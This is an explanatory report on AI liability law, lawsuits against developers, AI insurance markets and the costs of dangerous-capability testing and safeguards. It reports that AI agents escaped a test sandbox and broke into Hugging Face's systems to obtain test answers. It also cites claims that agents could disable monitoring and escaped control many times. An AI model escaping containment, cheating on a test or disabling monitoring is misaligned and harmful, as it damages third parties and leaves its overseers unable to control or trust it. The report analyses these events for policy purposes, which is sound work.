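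The directive leaves out many of the losses that a dangerous model might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Property used only for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability either. If a model shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the patient's family could have a claim, but the owners of a thousand factories shut down the same way would have to rely on ordinary national law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

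The Commission had proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with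 the test.

The case lacks some of the usual difficulties of proof because OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible and the victim is identifiable. It is harder to say what the case implies about misalignment. The case also suggests that a company can be negligent in how it tests, as well as by failing to test.

At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had considered it arguable whether the law's deception clause required a report, but thought it would be hard to show that an intrusion with limited damage demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

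### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16 under laws much older than SB 53. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the intrusion was foreseeable. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies, misleading the public about its safeguards and withholding information from his investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

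According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance because its models obstructed the use of other people's property and its practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device. He also sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He argues that the nuisance was unlawful, that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair, and that OpenAI's safety statements were fraudulent.

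He asks the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, fix the danger, repay money it gained through them, give up profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. He does not sue under SB 53, although its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. To do so, he would have had to show that the incident breached one of SB 53's narrow duties, and breaking an internal policy violates SB 53 only if the policy is part of the company's published framework.

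The smaller penalty could still add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because it counted the company's misleading communications as separate violations. If a court counted OpenAI's public safety statements similarly, the company could owe more for them than for the intrusion.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), he said that most cases were of low severity, with little or no impact, and that the company had investigated openly. OpenAI also denies that it has been uncooperative. A legal nonprofit has brought a separate suit over the same incident under California's computer crime law, which OpenAI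 has called completely without merit.

Bonta uses OpenAI's own research as evidence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cites the company's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a later paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers will notice that candid findings ended up in a complaint. But the same findings support the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger, which is the sort of fact a court needs.

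Bonta objects that OpenAI removes safeguards from experimental models, but testers have to do that to measure what a model can do. The court could make tests safer by requiring stronger containment and constant monitoring. But if its order discouraged developers from running models without safeguards, they could end up knowing less about their models.

### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

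Four days before Bonta, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing more advanced models.

The nonprofits sue only under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53, and ask for a court order rather than damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful: building AI that improves itself, building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack third parties or that can escape control. The groups also argue that these practices are a public nuisance. Much of their evidence is warnings by the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate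 of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. Persuading a judge to halt frontier AI development will be much harder. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). None had filed a response in court by the next day.

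A complete freeze would stop careful developers along with careless ones, so the suit gives a company little reason to test better than its rivals. Some of the states suing OpenAI want something closer to a testing requirement. According to Vinyas, their demands include a halt to developing or evaluating new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. Florida asked a judge in September to bar new models that lack outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in November.

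### Limiting liability in exchange for testing

A legislature could reward testing with protection from lawsuits, usually called a safe harbour, instead of threatening developers with larger damages. Congress did something similar after the September 11 attacks, when it let the Department of Homeland Security review anti-terrorism products and cap the liability of approved sellers at the amount of insurance they had to carry. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, which could then have used the certificate as a defence against injury claims. The Legislature did not pass it that year.

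A safe harbour can give developers a much stronger incentive to test than ordinary liability does. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages on average, and a $5 million test would reduce the risk by a tenth. Under ordinary liability, the test would save only $2 million in damages, so the developer would skip it. If passing the test removed all liability, that would save the full $20 million, so the developer would run the test.

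However, nine-tenths of the risk remains, and the developer no longer has to pay for the resulting harm. It has no financial reason to look for dangers beyond those the test covers, and victims go uncompensated. The quality of the test therefore becomes critical. A safe harbour for developers that follow their own frameworks, which SB 53 requires them to do, would let companies set the conditions for their own immunity. A milder version would have courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. This keeps some incentive to go beyond the required test, but makes the protection less valuable to developers.

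Developers disagree about whether they should get protection from liability in return for following rules. Anthropic (2026) called for binding federal rules in June but argued that complying with them should not give developers immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. According to a post by Sora on the Kirupa web forum, Anthropic also opposed an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability for major harms, which put it at odds with OpenAI. Anthropic's position would expose it to more lawsuits, but it would also expose competitors that test less.

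## What insurers cover, exclude and ask for

A developer with poor test results may have to pay an insurer more, accept less cover or go without. So far, though, insurers have sold AI cover mostly to businesses that use AI, and they ask about errors, data leaks and misbehaving agents much more than about biological weapons.

### How an underwriter sets a price

An underwriter decides whether to insure a client and on what terms. The underwriter estimates how often the client is likely to suffer a loss (frequency) and how much each loss will cost (severity), then multiplies the two to get the expected loss. The premium has to cover the expected loss plus the insurer's expenses, its profit and a margin for bad years. The underwriter also sets a limit, the most the policy will pay, and usually makes the client bear the first part of any loss.

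Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistake. The expected loss is $10,000 per client, or $10 million in total. If the mistakes are unrelated, total claims will fall between about $4 million and $16 million in most years, so a premium of $15,000 per client would usually cover them. A client whose agent fails half as often saves the insurer $5,000 a year on average. If the client can show this, the insurer can pass on some of the saving as a discount, which gives the client a reason to test.

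The policy limit weakens this incentive for the largest harms. In the earlier example, a $3 million test cuts the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected benefit of $10 million. If the developer's policy pays at most $50 million, the test saves the insurer only $500,000 on average, too little to justify a discount that would cover the test's cost. The rest of the benefit goes to potential victims, and to the developer to the extent that it could have paid the damages itself.

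### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

If all 1,000 clients use the same AI model and there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw hits them all, expected claims are still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs access to $1 billion every year. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer's costs rise by $50 million a year. That raises the cost per client from $10,000 to $60,000, which few would pay.

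In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, argue that dependence on a few AI developers could cause similarly widespread failures, and consider this the only truly new insurance problem AI raises. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not an AI provider's mistake that hits many companies at once.

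Rare events are also hard to price because insurers have no claims to learn from. The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk offers the lowest premium and wins the business, so it may be the one that has underestimated the risk most.

An engineered pandemic could also cause losses large enough to bankrupt insurers along with the developer. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. American property and liability insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in surplus capital, which they also need for hurricanes and car crashes.

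### The retreat from AI risks

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and a client could argue that they covered AI losses because nothing excluded them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it exposes them to risks they never charged for.

Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American insurers, responded with three exclusions that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, insurers had asked for them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each:

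| Form | Cover it removes for harm arising out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of a policy covering products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. Every frontier model fits this definition. Companies would normally rely on general liability insurance if people sued them over deaths or physical injuries. A developer with CG 40 47 in its policy would probably have no general liability cover for a biological attack planned with its model's help. It might have little anyway, since many insurers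 added exclusions for communicable disease after COVID-19.

The forms are optional. In July, Insurance Journal reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, did not know how many had adopted them. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer unable to exclude one uncertain risk might refuse the client altogether. That argument is reasonable for a small business that uses a chatbot, but much weaker for a frontier developer, because generative AI is most of what the developer sells.

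Some insurers have gone further and written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI, including claims over the client's AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued a developer's directors for neglecting safety tests, the exclusion would give the insurer strong grounds to refuse to pay. Leung and colleagues also list exclusions filed by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others, though an insurer that files an exclusion does not necessarily put it in every policy.

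The law firm Fenwick's guide for policyholders, *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, warns that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately. One AI failure can lead to claims over a data breach, a faulty product and misleading statements to investors, and each of a company's policies may exclude a different part. Cyber policies have changed least, because many insurers treat an AI-assisted break-in like any other, but these policies were not designed for harm caused by a model's responses to its users.

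An exclusion leaves the developer to pay for the whole loss, which gives a solvent company a reason to prevent it. But the exclusion also removes the outside underwriter who might have demanded tests and charged more for bad results.

### The new AI policies and the tests they require

While some insurers withdraw, others sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses as insured. Four of the best-known products work quite differently.

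| Product | What it insures | What the insurer looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure, since 2018 | An AI vendor's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform to a stated level | The model's measured performance, with regular reports afterwards |
| Armilla, since April 2025 | Liability for model errors and agent failures | An assessment of the model and how the client uses it |
| AIUC, launched July 2025 | Losses from AI agents, such as false answers, copyright infringement and leaked data | An audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
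| Testudo, since January 2026 | Liability of mid-sized businesses that use generative AI | The client's use of AI, and data on lawsuits over similar uses |

Under Munich Re's aiSure, a company selling fraud-detection software might promise a bank that the software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments. If it catches fewer, the vendor owes the bank compensation, which Munich Re covers. Munich Re can price this risk fairly well because the model makes thousands of decisions a day and its mistakes are easy to count. In 2025, the Financial Times illustrated Armilla's cover with a similar example, a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

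Leung and colleagues list maximum cover of $25 million for Armilla, which raised its limit in January 2026, and $50 million for AIUC. They give no dollar limit for Testudo or for Munich Re, which caps its exposure on each guarantee. Cover of $50 million is large compared with the likely losses from a chatbot that misquotes prices, but it would meet 5% of a $1 billion claim against a developer.

AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closest to making safety tests a condition of insurance. Its founders include a former Anthropic employee and the former chief operating officer of METR, the nonprofit evaluator. To be certified under its AIUC-1 standard, a company must have outsiders attack its AI agent and check it for false answers, harmful output and unsafe use of tools. The tests recur every few months, which matters for products that change often. The standard draws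 on public lists of AI weaknesses, including those from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software flaws. One of the most common AI weaknesses is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

None of the four insurers publicly requires a CBRN uplift study or an evaluation of the underlying model's hacking ability as a condition of cover. AIUC-1 calls for guardrails against cyberattacks and CBRN misuse, but a business can meet these requirements by documenting existing safeguards, which may be those of its model's developer. The standard doesn't measure what the model could do without these safeguards.

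Most of this follows from what customers want, as it does in government purchasing. A bank that buys AIUC's cover wants protection if its agent sends money to the wrong account, not if a stranger misuses the same underlying model. The tests could still affect developers indirectly, because a business that needs certification will prefer a model with well-documented safeguards. That gives the developer a commercial reason to publish evidence about its filters, but only a weak one to run an expensive laboratory study.

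### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues' study, first dated May 2026, is the most systematic comparison so far of AI threats and insurance. It compares 55 classes of threat with 14 AI insurance products, six traditional kinds of policy and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Using public evidence, three people independently marked each pairing as expressly covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, then settled disagreements by discussion. AI models helped them find sources and check consistency.

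Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no clear public position. Among the remaining 461, the coders judged 53% to be expressly covered, 27% silent and 20% excluded. AIUC's product appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and aiSure's 12. Berkley's absolute exclusion removed cover for 39.

These figures overstate what policyholders could collect. The coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, even though the contract might be narrower, so the study calls its count of covered threats an upper bound. The list also splits some dangers into several threats, so the 44 threats are not all separate kinds of loss. The study read Verisk's exclusions cautiously and counted only three threats as excluded, but it acknowledges that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more.

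The list of threats has no category for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes AI-assisted hacking, which several products appear to cover, but mainly for the companies under attack rather than the developer whose model the attackers used. It also includes "rogue agents", which the coders found expressly covered in five products, including Armilla's and AIUC's. Some insurers therefore cover a small-scale form of loss of control, in which one client's agent does something its owner didn't want.

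No product covered the accumulated losses if one developer's model failed at many businesses at once. The study tested this risk against six conditions for insurability, condensed from a 1982 list by the economist Baruch Berliner. An insurable risk strikes at random, has a probability and cost that someone can estimate, hits clients independently, has a maximum loss, carries an affordable premium, and is not caused intentionally by the client. A shared model's failure clearly violates the conditions on independence, maximum loss and affordability. A biological attack would probably also fail the condition on estimating probability, although the study does not address such attacks.

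In a companion study, four of the same researchers compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as the world changes, but the researchers found no recorded incident of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may go unreported, since a company has little reason to announce that its software got worse. But the mismatch suggests that insurers have started with the risks they can measure and sell cover for, which may not be the risks that are causing harm.

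### What the frontier developers can buy

Little is public about frontier developers' own insurance. In October 2025, Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover them. OpenAI had some cover for new AI risks through Aon, but the newspaper's sources disagreed about how much.

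Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on October 26. In it, the company says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warns that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Insurers may also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' account of the filing, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

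Companies write risk warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to include everything that might go wrong. The passage also gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The warning is still significant because the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in half a year and strong reasons to reassure investors, yet it told them that insurance might not be enough.

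Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a more ordinary claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also mentions uncapped promises to compensate others and the rising cost of directors' and officers' cover.

Anthropic is trying to get better insurance terms. In a job advertisement, it says its insurance program includes cyber, technology errors, directors' and officers', and property and casualty cover. It has since hired Monica Shokrai, who ran business risk and insurance at Google Cloud, to work with insurers on cover designed for AI, according to Coverager's *Anthropic hires Monica Shokrai to lead business risk and insurance*. This work could lead an insurer to ask for dangerous-capability test results, which Anthropic already has, but no frontier developer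 has announced a policy whose price depends on them.

A large developer could also set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. Fenwick suggests captives for AI risks that the market won't accept. A captive can put money aside in good years and buy cover from other insurers for larger losses. But it does little to discipline the developer, which owns the company that decides whether to give it a discount.

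### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from enormous claims, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, operators bought that cover and the government promised up to $500 million more. Later amendments replaced the government's share with money from the industry.

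The operator of a large American reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, payable over several years. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act caps the industry's liability at this amount, and Congress has committed to considering further help for victims. In a serious accident, operators give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has yet required the additional payments from all operators.

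In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that frontier AI developers be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and that they be required to insure against this liability. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government insure losses too large for any private insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

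The best argument for this is that a developer would have to convince an underwriter that is risking its own money before the developer could operate. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and AI insurers would need people who can judge an uplift study. A shared layer would also make each developer pay for its rivals' accidents. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies set up a joint institute that inspects and grades their plants, partly because they realised one operator's accident could ruin them all. AI developers that could face a $1 billion bill might similarly object if a competitor skipped its tests.

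The nuclear industry's figures suit AI poorly, however. If ten frontier developers had to match its $16 billion pool, each would owe about $1.6 billion after an accident. Google could pay that, but a young company might not survive it. Even if all ten paid, the pool would hold a thousandth of the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Private insurers might also refuse to sell the compulsory cover, in which case the law would amount to a ban unless the government sold the cover itself.

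A government backstop can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because taxpayers pay for harm above the cap. In nuclear power this subsidy may be small. The Congressional Budget Office valued it in 2008 at about $600,000 per reactor per year, based on estimates of how rare severe accidents are. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI. Trout's fee is meant to solve this problem, but experts would have to guess a probability that no one can check. Leung and colleagues rank a public backstop as the most exposed to careless behavior of the six remedies they compare. They also rank it as likely to appear last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

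The nuclear record also provides little evidence of what insurance achieves alone, because American reactors need a licence from a federal regulator that can inspect them and shut them down. Under SB 53, California has no such power over AI models, so an AI insurer would have much less regulation to rely on.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Compulsory insurance would improve testing only if insurers could tell good safety work from bad. The closest evidence on whether they can comes from cyber insurance, which companies have bought for more than two decades.

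The early evidence on cyber insurance was disappointing. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2019 that many of the pricing formulas in policies filed with American state regulators were crude. Some insurers based the price on a company's revenue and adjusted it slightly for security, and some had estimated prices by looking at competitors. Their questionnaires covered how much data a client held more than its technical defences. The law professor Shauhin Talesh was somewhat more favourable in 2018, finding that insurers had become a sort of compliance department for their clients, offering advice, training and emergency help after a breach. But in 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped.

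Cyber insurers became stricter after they lost money on heavy claims in 2020 and 2021 from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. According to the broker Marsh, US cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021. Many insurers also began to refuse clients that lacked basic protections such as secure backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could need these protections to renew its policy, even if it had ignored its own security staff for years.

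Companies very likely adopted these protections faster as a result. It is less certain that they suffered fewer attacks because of it, since police action and changes among the criminal gangs also affected the number. Marsh later compared clients' questionnaires with their claims and found that some measures, especially removing unnecessary features and access from computers, were associated with far fewer incidents. Insurers could now see which questions were worth asking, although part of the difference probably has other causes, since well-run companies may do many things right at once.

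Insurers also had to find out whether the answers were true. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had discovered a ransomware attack after taking out the policy, saying that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication much more widely than it did. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Losing cover after an attack is a severe penalty for a false answer, but the insurer learned of the problem only after the attack.

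Cyber insurers needed years of claims to learn which protections to demand. Underwriters of AI risk could learn the same way from intrusions by AI agents, which already happen and have rarely cost much so far. For biological weapons, they would have to rely on tests and expert judgement from the start, because the first claim could be larger than the whole insurance industry can pay.

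## What the tests and safeguards cost

A developer with Anthropic's revenue would spend very roughly $130 million to $610 million a year, or 0.4% to 1.9% of that revenue, on dangerous-capability tests and misuse safeguards. Developers rarely publish what they spend, so this estimate uses published prices where they exist and assumptions elsewhere. Most of the money would go to safeguards. The tests are cheap for a large company but could be a serious burden for a start-up.

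Developers pay to build and run tests, hire outside assessors, operate safeguards, and employ legal and reporting staff. Testing can also delay a release, but the estimate excludes the value of time lost to rivals, which depends on the market.

### Building and running the tests

SecureBio estimates that a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large uplift study costs millions. A benchmark also usually remains useful for a few generations of models, whereas an uplift study directly measures only the models its participants used. Cutting corners on a study is a poor way to save money, because one with ten friends and a rented laboratory produces little more than anecdotes. A badly designed study can even suggest that there is no risk when it could not have detected any.

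SecureBio suggests spreading the cost of a large study over later models. Researchers would record where a model's advice failed the participants, then check whether the model fails in the same way on benchmark questions about that laboratory step. If it does, developers could use the benchmark to estimate the danger from each new model for about a tenth of the cost.

Running a benchmark costs much less than building it, though the cost rises when a model reasons at length. Suppose a developer runs 500 tasks ten times each, and the model writes 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. At $25 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.7, the run costs $12,500. Twenty such benchmarks would cost $250,000 for each snapshot of the model. The developer would spend less than this, since the list price normally includes a profit.

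AI can also check the benchmarks themselves cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an AI auditor costs about $0.60 per task on average, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark.

### Outside assessors

Prices for outside assessments are mostly private, and they depend on how much the assessor examines. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, where auditors would take much less on trust.

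According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At an assumed $5,000 per person per day, their labour would cost $90,000, which gives a rough idea of the cost of a small assessment. The investigation was narrow, covering seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

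Goyal and colleagues also tested whether an auditor can make up for poor access with more data and computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries, and access to a model's internal workings. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer provided most of the benefit of access.

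A developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret could therefore sometimes pay for more queries instead. More queries would be a poor substitute when the auditor needs to know whether the developer is cheating. None of the three experiments concerned weapons or hacking, so the trade-off could be quite different in tests that do.

### What filters cost

The best public figures on the cost of a safeguard come from Anthropic's successive filters against CBRN misuse. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 user conversations.

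Anthropic then built a filter that reads each answer together with the question. It stopped more attacks but cost 50% more to run than the previous version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper two-stage design, like that of Fable's cyber filter. Only about 5.5% of the traffic reaches the larger classifier, and the first-stage detector costs almost nothing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made.

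Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new system adds roughly 1% to the model's computing, which is 3.5% of the overhead of the older filter. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of harmless requests for refusal. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, which would cost more than $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

Even a 1% increase in the cost of serving customers is a lot of money for a large developer. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure includes both training and serving customers. If half went to serving customers, a full year of serving them would cost about $8.9 billion. The newer filter would then add $89 million a year, and the first version would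 have added $2.1 billion. A company would save far more by engineering the filter better than by skipping its tests.

### Removing dangerous material from training

Filters do little for an open model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security-related data from two stages of training, while keeping general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

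To measure the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot ran an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

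The safeguard was meant to lower this score, but the 9.5-point loss also has a commercial cost. People who defend software need many of the same skills, and on this test the cuts put Kimi behind DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. Ordinary coding seems to have held up well. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one coding test, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, and a post on the Kimi blog gives 61.2% on long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. These scores don't measure how well the model would have coded with the deleted material. The safeguard may have had little effect on ordinary coding partly because it removed so little of the danger.

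### Official estimates and what they leave out

Legislatures' fiscal analyses often estimate a bill's cost to the state, but that figure gives little information about the cost to developers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a fiscal analysis estimating that the standards board proposed in a California bill on chatbots for children would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year.

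Agencies that do estimate companies' costs usually multiply hours of work by wages and by the number of companies affected. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines how economists working for California did this for new privacy rules. After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. They combined the wages of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers into a rate of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768 per company. For rules on automated decisions, they relied more on their own judgement to estimate 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000.

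A federal rule proposed in 2024 would have required developers of very large AI models to file quarterly reports. The Commerce Department expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divides this by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but it would be 1,000 hours each if only five companies had to report. Three industry groups said the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low.

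Rinehart then asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the work themselves.

| Rule | Official estimate, first year | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 hours | 400–580 for Claude and Grok together | see Claude | 90–250 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 450–640 | 480–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reports on large models | 333 hours per company | 1,140 | 380 | 280 |

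Rinehart concludes that officials probably underestimate these costs. That may be true, especially for later years, for which all three models' estimates of the work required by the California rules were much higher than the official ones. But ChatGPT's first-year figures are often below the official ones, and the estimates for the federal rule differ by a factor of four. Nobody has compared the models' estimates with what companies spent, so a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

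None of these figures includes a dangerous-capability test. The highest estimate for the federal reports is 1,140 hours, which would cost only about $450,000 at $395 an hour, a contractor's rate that Rinehart uses elsewhere.

Two widely quoted figures for the EU's AI Act are even less relevant because they concern high-risk applications such as hiring software. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats estimates that compliance could make up 17% of the cost of an AI system, or reach €400,000. The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, which estimated that meeting all the requirements would cost about €29,000 for a €170,000 system. That percentage applies to a company that does none of the required work already.

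In its impact assessment that year, the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for the same kind of system, about 4% of the system's cost, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The €400,000 figure appears to combine the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system with the cost of maintaining it for a year. The Commission made its estimates before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models, so they cannot include the cost of testing under Article 55.

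### A large developer's yearly bill

Doubling the first-half figures in Anthropic's accounts gives annual revenue of $32.6 billion and computing expense of $17.9 billion. The estimate splits the computing expense evenly between training and serving customers. The low case assumes four new models a year with one tested snapshot of each, and the high case assumes eight models with five tested snapshots of each. Staff numbers, salaries and the prices of individual studies are assumptions, not Anthropic's figures.

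| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building benchmarks | 5 at $50,000: $0.25 million | 20 at $500,000: $10 million |
| Uplift studies | 1 at $2 million: $2 million | 3 at $5 million: $15 million |
| Running benchmarks | 4 snapshots at $250,000: $1 million | 40 snapshots at $250,000: $10 million |
| Testing staff | 40 people at $500,000: $20 million | 150 people at $1 million: $150 million |
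| Outside assessors | 4 models at $90,000: $0.4 million | 8 models at $2 million: $16 million |
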